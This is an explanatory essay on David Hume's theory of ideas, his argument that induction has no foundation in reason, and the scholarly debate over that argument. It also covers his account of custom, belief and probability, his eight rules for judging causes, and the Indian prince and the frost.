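# Hume on Induction and Causation, and What His Empiricism Means for Forecasting

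## Hume's theory of ideas and the two kinds of reasoning

David Hume (1711–76) was a Scottish philosopher who asked how many of their beliefs about the world people could defend by argument. He is famous largely for arguing that no reasoning justifies inferring what people have not observed from what they have, and that nobody ever observes a cause compelling its effect. Everyone makes such inferences constantly, when sitting down to lunch as much as when forecasting next year's harvest, and philosophers have spent nearly three centuries trying to answer him. Both arguments start from his account of where thoughts come from and his division of reasoning into two kinds.

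Hume published *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739–40, while still in his twenties, and soon regretted it. According to Peter Millican's *Introduction* to the later book (2007), Hume was already recasting the work before its last volume was printed. The result was *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), which scholars call the first *Enquiry* because a second, on morals, followed in 1751. The first *Enquiry* is shorter and clearer than the *Treatise* and contains much less psychology. The *Treatise* often gives more of the steps, so anyone studying the arguments needs both.

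Scholars cite the two books by paragraph. T 1.3.6.4 means *Treatise*, Book 1, Part 3, Section 6, paragraph 4, and E 4.18 means the first *Enquiry*, Section 4, paragraph 18. Some writers add the part number, so E 4.2.18 and E 4.18 are the same paragraph. A number after SBN is a page number in the older Selby-Bigge and Nidditch editions.

### Impressions, ideas and the copy principle

Hume calls anything present to the mind a perception, and he divides perceptions into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations, emotions and desires as someone experiences them, such as the pain of a burn or a fit of anger. Ideas are the fainter copies the person has when later remembering the burn, imagining another or thinking about burns. Some impressions arise from ideas rather than directly from the senses. For example, the memory of a pain can produce fear, a new impression that Hume calls an impression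 of reflection. He needs this category later, when he looks for the impression from which the idea of necessity is copied.

Hume distinguishes impressions from ideas by their "force and vivacity" (E 2.3). This is not a very good criterion. He admits that fever or madness can make thoughts nearly as strong as sensations, and Millican points out that thinking about one's sweetheart can be vivid while watching paint dry is dull. But the contrast Hume wants, between feeling something and thinking about it, is familiar, and little in his later arguments depends on how one measures vivacity.

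Perceptions are also either simple or complex. The colour, taste and smell of an apple are distinct simple perceptions, and the apple as a whole is a complex one. People can form complex ideas of things they have never encountered, such as a golden mountain, by joining ideas they already have. Complex ideas are made from simple ones, and Hume states in *Of Ideas, their Origin, Composition, Connexion, Abstraction, &c*, the opening part of the *Treatise*, that every simple idea, when it first appears, derives from a simple impression that it resembles (T 1.1.1.7). Commentators call this the copy principle.

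Hume supports the rule with evidence. He thinks anyone who looks will find a matching impression for each simple idea, and he challenges doubters to produce an exception. He traces even the idea of God, which Descartes took to be inborn, to the goodness and wisdom people find in their own minds, enlarged without limit. The impression also comes first. A child gets the idea of scarlet by being shown something scarlet, whereas merely thinking of scarlet makes nobody see it. People who lack an impression also lack the matching idea. Those born blind have no idea of colour, and nobody who has never tasted a pineapple can form an accurate idea of its taste. Since impressions and ideas are constantly paired, and the impression constantly comes first, Hume concludes that impressions cause ideas.

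The copy principle is itself an empirical generalisation, inferred from observed cases, so it can only be as secure as the kind of reasoning Hume is about to examine.

Hume himself gives an exception to his rule that simple ideas are copied from impressions (T 1.1.1.10; E 2.8). Suppose a man has seen every colour except one shade of blue, and someone lays out all the other blues from deepest to lightest. He will notice a gap where neighbouring shades differ more than they do elsewhere. Hume thinks nearly everyone will agree that the man can supply the missing shade from his own imagination, which means that he has a simple idea with no impression behind it. Hume then declares the case too unusual to justify changing the rule.

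This looks cavalier, since Hume has just challenged his readers to find one counterexample. Millican defends him by arguing that the mind can mix ideas it already has to produce an intermediate one, so the materials still come from experience. This preserves the principle's empiricist point but not quite its strict form, because Hume insists that each shade gives a distinct idea, independent of the rest. It is harder to see how a disputed idea, such as necessity, could arise in the same way, which matters more. The man in Hume's example can see a gap in a graded series of blues, but no one has identified a series of impressions with a gap that necessity would fill.

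Hume uses the principle mainly as a test of meaning. When someone suspects that a philosophical term has no meaning, he advises asking "from what impression is that supposed idea derived?" (E 2.9). If nobody can name one, the suspicion grows. Hume does not say that this settles the matter, which is prudent because he allows the shade of blue as an exception. In the *Treatise* he uses the test aggressively, to reject the ideas of material substance and of a simple, individual self. In the *Enquiry* he mostly uses it to clarify ideas, chiefly the idea of necessary connection, the supposed tie between a cause and its effect.

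### Two kinds of truth, two kinds of reasoning

At the start of Section 4 of the *Enquiry*, Hume divides the objects of human inquiry into relations of ideas and matters of fact. A relation of ideas is a truth that thought alone can establish, and its denial is a contradiction. His examples include Pythagoras's theorem and the proposition that three times five equals half of thirty. Such truths would hold even if the world contained no triangles and nothing to count. A matter of fact is a truth about the world, and we can conceive its denial without contradiction. It is a matter of fact that the sun will rise tomorrow and that stones fall when dropped. A stone that hung in the air would astonish everybody, but we can conceive of one without contradiction.

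Hume's division concerns how people can know a truth, not where they got the ideas in it. Millican's example is the statement that all bachelors are unmarried. People have to acquire the idea of a bachelor from experience, but once they have it, they can see that the statement is true without conducting a survey.

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds (E 4.18). Demonstrative reasoning concerns relations of ideas, and each step is certain from the ideas alone. The proof of Pythagoras's theorem is an example, and so is the argument that there is a prime greater than two because three is such a prime. Probable reasoning concerns matters of fact. A man who gets a letter from a friend in France concludes that the friend is there, and a castaway who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. In the *Enquiry* Hume usually calls this "moral reasoning", but in this eighteenth-century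 usage "moral" has nothing to do with ethics. "Probable" does not imply real doubt either, since expecting a dropped stone to fall is also probable reasoning.

Hume reaches this division differently in the *Treatise*. In *Of knowledge and probability*, he lists seven relations between things, four of which depend only on the ideas compared: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions in quantity or number. People see the first three at a glance, so only quantity and number leave room for a long proof. The *Overview of Treatise Book 1 Part 3, Sections 1-10* points out that this more or less confines useful demonstration to mathematics and raises an awkward question about what kind of reasoning Hume's own philosophy uses. The *Overview* also notes that Hume changed his mind about geometry. In the *Treatise* he says geometry is not perfectly exact, since its first principles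 come from how lines and figures look, but in the *Enquiry* he puts it alongside arithmetic and algebra.

### Empiricism and the rationalist case against it

Empiricism is the view that experience is the only source of our ideas and of our knowledge of the world beyond our own minds. Experience here includes awareness of one's own thoughts and feelings as well as sensation. John Locke, whose *Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690) raised many of the questions Hume took up, compared the mind to white paper on which experience writes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rationalism vs. Empiricism* (2004), most empiricists accept that reason can also give us some knowledge, through intuition and deduction, but only of relations among our own ideas.

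Rationalists thought that reason could establish more than Hume allowed. René Descartes claimed to know by intuition and deduction that God exists and that mind and body are distinct substances. He also held that the essence of matter is spatial extension, from which its basic properties should follow by logic. He reasoned, for instance, that matter must be inert because extension alone contains no power to start a change. Millican writes that this geometry never yielded precise laws of motion, and in 1687 Isaac Newton proved results that ruled out the whirlpools of matter with which Descartes had explained the planets' motion.

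Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had a better argument, in a passage reproduced by Wikipedia (2015). No number of confirming instances can show that a general truth is necessary, since events may turn out differently next time. But arithmetic and geometry contain necessary truths, so their principles must have a proof that does not depend on instances or the senses, even though nobody would have thought of those principles without the senses.

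Hume could accept nearly all of this. He agrees that no number of instances can show that a truth is necessary, and that arithmetic does not rest on counting things. He disagrees with Leibniz about what reason can establish outside mathematics. The claim that God exists is a claim about what there is, and on Hume's view anyone can conceive the denial of such a claim, so no demonstration can establish it. Hume also asks what past cases can show about the next case if, as Leibniz says, they cannot show that a truth is necessary.

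Later writers applied the labels "empiricist" and "rationalist" to philosophers such as Locke, Hume and Descartes. John Norton notes in *The Early Empiricist Tradition* (2022) that neither Locke nor Hume called himself an empiricist. In their day the word suggested a quack doctor, and the title of a 1712 essay equated the growth of empiricism with the encouragement of quacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Continental Rationalism*, the habit of sorting these philosophers into two opposing camps dates from Hegel's time, the early nineteenth century. The division fits them only loosely, since Descartes gave experiment a large place in natural science and Locke believed that reason could prove the existence of God.

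### Why only causation reaches beyond memory and the senses

Hume claims that all beliefs about things we neither perceive nor remember rest on cause and effect (E 4.4). A letter from a friend in France supports the belief that he is there because his being there caused him to write it. A voice in the dark is evidence of a person because people produce voices. We can also infer one effect of a cause from another. Heat and light are both effects of fire, so someone who sees the light may infer the heat.

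In the *Treatise* (T 1.3.2.1–3), Hume argues by elimination that causation is the only relation that can by itself take us beyond the senses. He starts from his list of seven relations. Four depend on ideas alone and give no information about what exists out of sight. That leaves identity, position in time and place, and causation. When two things are in view, we see where they are, which Hume counts as perception rather than reasoning. Once they are out of view, beliefs about their identity or position need causal support. Someone who returns to a room and takes the chair there to be the same chair assumes that nothing has replaced it in the meantime. Someone who finds two things always side by side supposes that a hidden cause keeps them together.

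Norton finds the restriction excessive, with some justification. A birdwatcher can expect the next swan to be white without any opinion about what makes swans white. Hume would presumably reply that she is tacitly assuming some cause. The disagreement matters little, because an expectation based only on a regularity also goes beyond what anyone has observed, so we can still ask what justifies it.

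### Induction, and the example of bread

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved cases or to a general rule. The unobserved cases need not be in the future. For example, a castaway who finds a watch on a desert island infers that people were once there. Hume's examples usually go from past cases to the next one, and rarely to a universal law. Millican notes that Hume never used the word "induction" for either kind of inference. Later philosophers applied the term to his problem.

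Hume's demonstrative reasoning differs from deduction, which is inference in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, from the premises that every loaf from a certain bakery is nourishing and that this loaf comes from there, it follows deductively that this loaf is nourishing. But the conclusion is a matter of fact, and nobody could know the first premise without experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* therefore reads "demonstrative" as covering any reasoning that does not appeal to what we learn from observation. Scholars dispute the exact boundary, but this reading fits Hume's text well.

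Mathematical induction, despite the name, is a form of deduction. To prove that every whole number from 1 upwards has some property, one proves that 1 has it, and that whenever a number *k* has it, *k* + 1 has it too. For example, the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*². This holds for *n* = 1. If the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*², adding the next one, 2*k* + 1, gives *k*² + 2*k* + 1, which is (*k* + 1)². So it holds for every *n*. Checking individual cases does not prove that a formula holds for every whole number. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

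Outside mathematics, nobody has a proof that what held in one case will hold in the next. Hume holds that people learn about causes only from experience. Adam, on his first day and with perfect powers of reason, could not have told from the look of water that it would drown him (E 4.6). Hume also gives the example of bread (E 4.16). People can sense its colour, weight and consistency, but none of these reveals what makes it nourish a human body. Because similar bread has nourished them before, they eat a new loaf and confidently expect the same result. Hume distinguishes the proposition that bread of this appearance has always nourished from the proposition that other bread of the same appearance will nourish. He grants that people always infer the second from the first, and even that they do so justly, but he asks anyone who insists that a chain of reasoning connects the two to produce that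 reasoning.

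## The argument that induction has no foundation in reason

Hume admits that failing to find an argument does not show that there is none (E 4.17). So he goes through the kinds of argument he recognises and tries to show that none of them could lead someone from the loaves already eaten to a conclusion about the next one. He first set this out in 1739, in a few short paragraphs of *Of the inference from the impression to the idea* (T 1.3.6), while looking for the source of the idea of necessary connection. He soon gave it more prominence. As Millican (2012) points out in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*, the argument takes up 8 of the 35 paragraphs in the *Abstract*, Hume's 1740 summary of the *Treatise*, and nearly all of Section 4 of the first *Enquiry*.

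### The argument step by step

The argument concerns the inference from "every loaf of this appearance has nourished me" to "the next loaf of this appearance will nourish me". The steps below mostly follow the *Enquiry*, though Hume leaves some of them unstated. Their wording draws partly on the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

1. Anyone who infers that the next loaf will nourish assumes the uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
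2. Nobody can perceive that this principle is true or see it at a glance, so if reason supports the principle, some argument must support it.
3. Every argument is either demonstrative or probable.
4. A demonstrative argument establishes only truths whose denial is a contradiction.
5. The denial of the uniformity principle is not a contradiction, because people can conceive of a change in the course of nature.
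6. So no demonstrative argument establishes the uniformity principle (from 4 and 5).
7. Every probable argument assumes the uniformity principle.
8. No argument can support a principle that it assumes.
9. So no probable argument supports the uniformity principle (from 7 and 8).
10. So no argument supports the uniformity principle, and reason does not support the inference about the next loaf.

Hume's reason for the first step is that people learn about causes only from experience, as the example of Adam and the water illustrates. Someone who had never seen a collision could watch one billiard ball roll towards another and have no idea whether the second would move, the first would bounce back or both would stop dead (E 4.10). The motions of the two balls are distinct events, and no one could work out the second by examining the first. People therefore rely on past collisions, which are a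 guide to the next one only if it is like them. They rely on past loaves in the same way.

Hume argues that no demonstration could establish the uniformity principle, because we can imagine the course of nature changing without contradiction. He asks his readers to imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, but tastes of salt or burns like fire. He also imagines trees that flourish in December and January and decay in May and June (E 4.18).

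The only remaining possible support for the uniformity principle is experience, and Hume says that arguing for it from experience is "going in a circle" (E 4.19). People have expected the unobserved to resemble the observed countless times and have usually been right, but this record consists entirely of observed cases. To conclude from it that the principle will also hold next time, one has to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which is the principle itself.

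In the *Treatise*, Hume considers a more promising reply (T 1.3.6.8–10), which is that bread that nourished us must have had a power to nourish, and whatever has this power will nourish again. Hume grants for the sake of argument that such powers exist. But he argues that past meals show at most that those loaves had the power at that time, and we can see only that the next loaf looks the same. He then asks why bread that looks the same should have the same power. Anyone who answers that it always has is appealing to experience again, so Hume can ask the same question of that answer, and of any later answer that relies on experience.

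A modern chemist knows far more about bread, such as how much starch it contains and how enzymes break starch down. This knowledge can expose a bad loaf that looks fine. But it does not answer Hume, because all the evidence that enzymes break down starch comes from starch they have already broken down.

### Whether the two kinds of argument cover everything

Whether every argument is either demonstrative or probable depends on what the two words mean. If "demonstrative" means deductive and "probable" means everything else, then every argument is one or the other, but step 4 fails, as the deductive argument about the bakery shows.

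The broader reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides arguments by whether they appeal to experience, so every argument again falls on one side or the other. But step 4 now needs a defence, because Hume has to show that thought alone can never establish a matter of fact, and he cannot make that true by definition. Immanuel Kant later argued that thought alone can establish some truths about the world of experience, including truths about causes.

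Hume concedes that his list of the sources of knowledge may be incomplete (E 4.22), so he adds the example of a child who burns a hand on a candle and afterwards keeps away from flames (E 4.23). He argues that if the child learned this through an argument, it must be simple enough for an infant, and anyone who believes in it should be able to produce it at once. An intricate argument would not do, because the child could not have used it. The example is good evidence that people do not reason their way to trusting experience, but much weaker evidence that no supporting argument exists. People counted correctly for thousands of years before anyone wrote down axioms for arithmetic, and someone might likewise find a defence of induction that no child ever used.

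Step 5 relies on what people can conceive as a guide to what is possible, and this guide sometimes fails. Someone who doesn't know Euclid's proof can suppose that there is a largest prime number, although the supposition is contradictory. Hume asks for a clear and distinct conception, but a confused one can seem clear to the person who has it. So the idea of bread that fails to nourish might also contain an unnoticed contradiction. That would require a logical connection between two separate events, eating the bread and being well afterwards, and nobody has found one.

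Someone might also object that powers belong to a thing's nature, so that stuff which failed to nourish would not be bread. Even if this is right, a person deciding whether the food on a plate is bread in this sense has only its appearance and past experience to go on. Hume needs only the claim that thought alone cannot rule out a change in nature, not the claim that nature could change. Millican notes that Hume holds in the *Treatise* that whatever people clearly conceive is possible, but in the *Enquiry* only that it implies no contradiction. The second wording is safer, and the argument about bread works just as well with it.

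### One uniformity principle or many

In the *Treatise*, Hume states the uniformity principle as the claim that unobserved instances must resemble observed ones and that nature "continues always uniformly the same" (T 1.3.6.4). Taken literally, this is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect that they will be under 40 on the next. Hume knows that resemblance can mislead, and remarks that eggs look alike but nobody expects them all to taste the same (E 4.20).

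A weaker principle, that nature is uniform in some respects, may well be true, but it cannot support an inference about bread because it leaves open whether the effect of bread is one of those respects. Miller (1995), in *How little uniformity need an inductive inference presuppose?*, mentions the difficulty of finding a version of the uniformity principle that is not "uninterestingly false". Nelson Goodman later treated the question of which patterns people may extend as a separate problem.

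The philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha think that Hume made a logical mistake here, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a quantifier shift. Every person has a mother, but it does not follow that one woman is the mother of everybody. Similarly, every induction may assume something about the unobserved without there being one thing that they all assume. If A(*x*, *y*) means that induction *x* assumes *y*, then

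∀*x* ∃*y* A(*x*, *y*) does not entail ∃*y* ∀*x* A(*x*, *y*).

Hume needs the second formula to establish circularity. A probable argument for one assumption is not circular if it relies on a different assumption.

This is a fair criticism of the argument as Hume states it. Someone who expects the next loaf to nourish may be assuming only that loaves that look like it contain much the same ingredients. They might base this on what bakers have done in the past and the assumption that bakers do not suddenly change their recipes. That assumption will rest on evidence about habits, prices, or the law on selling food. None of these claims is the uniformity principle, and none supports itself.

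But each of these claims goes beyond what anyone has observed, so each needs support from a further claim that does the same, and the result is a regress instead of a circle. Sober thinks the sceptical conclusion still more or less holds. Okasha suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle, and John Norton, who holds that particular facts rather than general rules justify inductions, thinks the regress ends harmlessly. Hume's reply about powers in the *Treatise* already produces a regress.

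Replacing the circle with a regress does not seem to help much with Hume's question. Nobody has infinite evidence, so in practice the series about bread, bakers and prices will stop after a few steps, at a claim about unobserved cases for which the person has no further argument. We can also state the problem without the uniformity principle. What people have observed is logically consistent with the next loaf being poisonous, and thought alone does not rule this out. Any argument that does rule it out must rely on a further claim about the unobserved, and the same question then arises about that claim.

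The criticism matters in practice because people can check whether the baker has changed the flour, while a single principle covering the whole of nature is too vague to test. Sober and Okasha think we can doubt one induction without doubting all of them.

### Not certain, not supported, not justified

People draw at least three conclusions from Hume's argument. The mildest is that induction is not certain. This follows because people can conceive of a bad loaf, and it was already known in 1739. Lipton, in *Waiting for Hume*, cites the ancient Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that the cases left out of an induction may contradict its general conclusion. Francis Bacon called induction by simple counting "childish".

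The second conclusion is that no argument would give someone who does not already trust induction a reason to trust it. This follows from Hume's premises, with the regress in place of the circle if necessary, provided that thought alone cannot establish matters of fact and that circular arguments give no support. Some philosophers deny one of these assumptions, including a few who defend certain circular arguments.

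The third conclusion, that inductive beliefs are unjustified, follows only with another premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies one, that an inference is justified only if a chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion. Hume never states this premise, and there are good reasons to doubt it. For instance, any argument that memory is reliable has to use remembered facts about how often it has been right, yet few people would conclude that beliefs based on memory are never justified.

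Giving up certainty does not answer Hume's argument, which applies equally to the conclusion that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. If "probably" means that most loaves of this kind nourish, including the ones nobody has eaten yet, then this conclusion is also a claim about unobserved cases. Anyone can conceive of a future in which most such loaves are poisonous, and past loaves are evidence against that future only if the uneaten loaves resemble them.

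"Probably" may instead mean that the evidence makes it reasonable to expect nourishment, even if the expectation turns out to be wrong. This reply is better, and step 4 does not answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that being able to conceive of a bad loaf does not rule out a demonstration that a bad loaf is unlikely. Hume can answer with his claim that, before experience, every effect is "entirely arbitrary" (E 4.11). Millican stresses this passage because Hume claims there both that other outcomes are conceivable and that thought alone gives no reason to favour one outcome over another.

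A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that each of eleven loaves either nourishes or does not, which gives 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible sequences. If reason alone gives no grounds for favouring any of them, it may seem natural to treat them all as equally probable. Now suppose that the first ten loaves nourish. Two sequences are left, one in which the eleventh loaf nourishes and one in which it does not. They are still equally probable, so the probability that the eleventh loaf nourishes is 1/2, as it was at the start. To get a higher figure, one must begin by giving more probability to sequences in which the loaves are alike, and this is a form of the uniformity principle.

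Hume also notes that people are much surer after a hundred cases than after one, although the hundred are just like the one. He cannot think of any reasoning that would explain the difference (E 4.20). A statistician would say that a hundred good loaves make it less likely that the first was a fluke, which is true if flukes are independent and fairly rare. But these are assumptions about loaves, and Hume could ask what supports them.

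### What Hume meant by his conclusion

For a long time most readers thought that Hume drew the third conclusion and was condemning induction. Barry Stroud, whom Millican quotes, summed up Hume's position on this reading as the view that "all possible beliefs about the unobserved are tied for last place" in reasonableness. Antony Flew and David Stove thought that Hume reached this conclusion by assuming that an inference is justified only if its premises guarantee its conclusion. Stove adds, in *Its Structure and Content*, that Hume gives a clear argument for scepticism only about predictions, not about every kind of induction.

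Many passages support the sceptical reading. Hume writes that even after observing a constant conjunction "we have no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond our experience (T 1.3.12.20). He calls Section 4 of the *Enquiry* "Sceptical Doubts", and in Section 12 he grants that the sceptic who urges these doubts has "ample matter of triumph" (E 12.22). But if Hume thought all beliefs about the unobserved equally unreasonable, it is hard to see why he wrote about politics, economics and history, or insisted that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence" (E 10.4). Flew accused him of inconsistency on this point.

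In the late 1990s Don Garrett and David Owen proposed that Hume was doing psychology. On Garrett's reading, Hume asks what causes people to make inductive inferences and answers that it is not further reasoning: "reasoning cannot cause the crossing of an inductive gap" (quoted in Qu, *Hume's Positive Argument on Induction*). Owen's more specific version draws on John Locke's view that people reason by finding intermediate ideas that link a premise to a conclusion. Owen takes Hume to deny that people do this when they expect bread to nourish.

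Garrett and Owen can point to Hume's opening question, whether "we are determin'd by reason" or by an association of ideas (T 1.3.6.4), and to his answer that the mind "is not determin'd by reason" (T 1.3.6.12). Both seem to be about causes. So does the passage about the child and the candle, whose conclusion Hume says is the proposition he meant to establish. He also still treats finding causes and effects as a task for reason (T 3.1.1.12), which would be odd if he had shown that it was unreasonable.

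This reading does not fit well with Hume's dismissal of the probable argument as circular. Circularity is a fault in a justification, but a circular argument can still cause a belief, and such arguments often persuade people. Millican gives the example of Hume's friend Richard Price, who held that we see intuitively that every event has a cause, and that a constant course of events must therefore come from constantly operating causes. Hume would have thought this a bad argument, but a bad argument might still be what leads people to trust experience, and Section 4 does not rule this out.

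Loeb (2006), in *Psychology, epistemology, and skepticism in Hume's argument about induction*, answers this by reading Hume as assuming that induction is justified. On this reading, Hume can ignore bad arguments because they could not produce justified beliefs. Since there is no good argument either, the justification must come from custom, Hume's name for the habit of expecting what has usually followed before. This would repair the logic. However, the closest Hume comes to stating this assumption in Section 4 is to allow, "if you please", that people may "justly" infer the one proposition about bread from the other (E 4.16), which is a rather offhand way to introduce such an important premise.

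Qu observes that most people in both camps agree that reasoning does not cause the inductive step and that this matters for justification. They disagree about which of these claims is Hume's conclusion. Owen objects that if Hume's problem were about justification, a psychological account of custom would not solve it. Qu replies by citing Hume's statement in the *Enquiry* that if argument does not lead the mind to take this step, some other principle "of equal weight and authority" must do so (E 5.2). A mere cause would have weight but hardly authority, so Qu concludes that Hume denies induction one kind of justification and grants it another.

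Millican now holds that Hume gives a sceptical argument but does not draw a sceptical moral from it. On this reading, induction has no independent support from reason, but Hume thinks only a rationalist prejudice would lead anyone to abandon it because of this. This reading fits the texts best because it explains both Hume's worry about circular arguments and his continued reliance on experience. It also agrees with Hume's reply to the critic who says his conduct refutes his doubts: "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point" (E 4.21). As a philosopher, he adds, he still wants to know what the inference rests on.

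## Habit, degrees of belief and Hume's rules for weighing evidence

In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Section 5 of the *Enquiry*, Hume answers that inference from experience rests on custom. He uses "custom" or "habit" for any tendency to repeat something that comes from having done it before rather than from reasoning (E 5.5). People who have always felt heat near flames expect heat when they see another flame, without going through any argument. Hume does not claim to know why people form expectations this way, and he thinks custom may be the furthest back anyone can trace the explanation.

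Hume observes that people become more confident after seeing repeated cases, and he cannot trace this extra confidence to any reasoning. A geometer, who relies on reasoning, learns as much about circles from one circle as from all the circles in the universe. Habits grow with repetition, so Hume concludes that the extra confidence comes from habit.

Adults often infer a cause from a single case. Someone who falls ill after eating a strange berry will avoid it from then on. Hume allows for this in *Of the probability of causes*, where he says that people can build an argument on a single experiment if they have prepared and examined it properly (T 1.3.12.3). Their long experience of like causes producing like effects has formed a habit, which they apply to the new case.

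### Belief as a way of conceiving something

Expecting heat is more than thinking of it. Hume argues that belief differs from imagination in how the thought feels. Belief cannot be an extra idea attached to the thought, because people can join ideas as they like and would then be able to believe whatever they wished (E 5.10). They can imagine a man's head on a horse's body, but they cannot choose to believe that such an animal has lived. Hume describes belief as a "more vivid, lively, forcible, firm, steady conception" of something than imagination alone can produce (E 5.12).

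The extra liveliness comes from something the person is perceiving or remembering. A portrait of an absent friend enlivens the thought of him, provided it looks like him, and the sight of a flame enlivens the thought of heat. Hume says that without a perception or memory to start from, a chain of inferences is merely hypothetical, however well its steps are connected (E 5.7). A traveller who finds grand ruins in a desert can infer that civilised people once lived there, but he could not infer this without finding the ruins or something like them.

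Liveliness is a poor measure of belief. A horror film can be far more vivid than the belief that the cinema has a fire exit. Hume seems aware of the problem, since he apologises for using so many adjectives and adds that beliefs carry more weight in thought and govern action. This addition helps a good deal, because the audience staying in their seats is good evidence that they don't believe the monster is real.

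Hume thinks people are fortunate to have this instinct. Reason is slow, absent in infants and prone to mistakes, so it would be risky to depend on it for survival (E 5.22). He finds a "pre-established harmony" between people's expectations and the course of nature (E 5.21). This harmony helps explain how humans have survived so far, but it does not show that custom will keep working.

### How belief divides when experience is mixed

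In *Of the probability of chances*, Hume separates three grades of evidence (T 1.3.11.2). Knowledge comes from comparing ideas, as in arithmetic. Proofs are arguments from experience that leave no room for doubt, such as the argument that the sun will rise tomorrow. He thinks anyone who called the sunrise merely probable would look ridiculous. Probability, which he now uses in a narrower sense than before, is evidence that leaves people uncertain.

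Hume's example is a die with one figure on four faces and a second figure on the other two. Past experience of gravity and solid cubes makes the thrower expect it to land with some face up. Nothing favours any one face, so the expectation splits into six equal parts. Four parts combine in the thought of the first figure and two in the thought of the second. The thrower therefore expects the first figure, but with some hesitation.

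Hume thinks it is empty to say that the first figure is more likely because it is on more faces, since "more likely" here just means "on more of the equally likely faces" (T 1.3.11.8). He asks why counting faces should make anyone believe anything, and his answer is again that the mind works this way.

Hume treats observed frequencies much as he treats the faces of a die. Suppose someone has found by long observation that nineteen of every twenty ships that go to sea return (T 1.3.12.11). Watching twenty ships leave port, this person pictures nineteen coming back and one lost. When the person considers a single ship, Hume thinks the nineteen pictures of a safe return merge into one strong expectation, which the picture of a wreck weakens a little.

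In *Of Miracles*, Hume turns this into advice. A wise man proportions his belief to the evidence by counting the cases on each side and subtracting the smaller number from the larger (E 10.4). A hundred cases against fifty leave him doubtful, while a hundred against one make him fairly confident.

Taken literally, subtraction gives bad results. Records of 100 against 50 and 51 against 1 both leave 50, though the second is much better. Dividing the difference by the total number of cases solves this, giving 50/150, or 1/3, for the first record and 50/52, or about 0.96, for the second. For the ships it gives 18/20. Hume probably wants proportions anyway, because in *Of Probability* he gives each outcome a weight in proportion to how often it has occurred (E 6.4).

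Hume also notices that people prefer a conclusion supported by 10,001 cases to one supported by 10,000, although nobody could feel that one idea was livelier than the other (T 1.3.12.24). He explains that they learn from small numbers that more cases count for more, and extend this to large numbers as a general rule. So custom includes habits about how to use evidence, which people can apply deliberately.

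A cause sometimes fails, as when opium does not bring sleep. A peasant whose clock has stopped can say only that it often goes wrong. A clockmaker knows that the same spring always drives the wheels in the same way, so he looks for an obstacle, perhaps a grain of dust (T 1.3.12.5). Hume says that both still draw the same kind of inference from a mixed record. This is true only until someone opens the clock, because the clockmaker may then find out when it will stop instead of relying, like the peasant, on how often it has stopped before.

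### The eight rules for judging causes

As far as thought alone can tell, "Any thing may produce any thing" (T 1.3.15.1). Hume, in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, offers eight rules for finding out from experience which things do. In modern words they are:

1. A cause and its effect are next to each other in space and time.
2. The cause comes before the effect.
3. The cause and the effect constantly occur together.
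4. The same cause always has the same effect, and the same effect always has the same cause.
5. If several different things have the same effect, they have it because of something they share.
6. If two similar things have different effects, the reason is something in which they differ.
7. If an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, it is a sum of smaller effects, each produced by a part of the cause.
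8. If something exists for a while at full strength without a certain effect, it is not the whole cause of that effect.

The clockmaker can use most of these rules. Suppose she has two clocks of the same pattern, and one keeps stopping. The same mechanism should work in the same way (rule 4), so she looks for a difference between them (rule 6). She finds that the faulty clock has dust in its wheels and hangs near a window. She then examines other clocks that customers have brought in because they stopped. All have dust in the wheels but few hung near windows, so she suspects the dust (rule 5). She cleans the faulty clock and it runs for weeks. She puts the dust back and it stops within days, as rules 2 and 3 lead her to expect. But the clock kept time for several days with the dust in it, so the dust cannot be the whole cause (rule 8). She sees from her notes that the clock has stopped only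 on frosty nights, when the oil thickens, so the window also played a part by letting in the cold.

She would need rule 7 if more dust made the clock lose more minutes a day. Hume illustrates a warning about this rule with heat: reducing a pleasant heat reduces the pleasure, but increasing it beyond some point causes pain. So a pattern can hold throughout the range people have tried and fail just outside it.

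The second half of rule 4 looks false, since drowning and poison both cause death. Hume would have to say either that the two deaths are different effects or that they share some hidden cause. He also says that he derives rule 4 from experience, so the rules are a method for people who already rely on induction and cannot be used to answer his own argument about it.

The rules also don't list which differences are worth checking. The clockmaker ignored the colour of the clocks because colour has never affected a clock in her experience. Hume admits that such rules are easy to invent and extremely difficult to apply. Nearly everything depends on many circumstances at once, and finding out which are essential takes new experiments, which can also be disputed. He expects even more difficulty in studying people, who often don't know their own motives.

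### The Indian prince and the frost

John Locke told a story about a king of Siam who heard from a Dutch ambassador that water in Holland sometimes froze hard enough in winter to bear an elephant. The king replied that he was now sure the ambassador was lying. Hume added his own version to the *Enquiry* in 1750, with an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly" (E 10.10), although the reports were true.

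In Section 10, Hume argues that uniform experience counts heavily against any report of a miracle, such as a dead man's return to life. He discusses ice because critics could object that the same argument would stop people in hot countries from believing in it.

Hume answers that frost did not conform to the prince's experience but was not contrary to it either. A report that a river had frozen in the heat of Sumatra would be contrary to experience, because people there have always seen water stay liquid in that climate. But they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there (E 10.10, note 22). Severe cold is a new experiment for them, and its result is uncertain. Analogy gives them only a conjecture, and Hume thinks it would mislead them here, because water turns solid all at once instead of thickening gradually as it cools.

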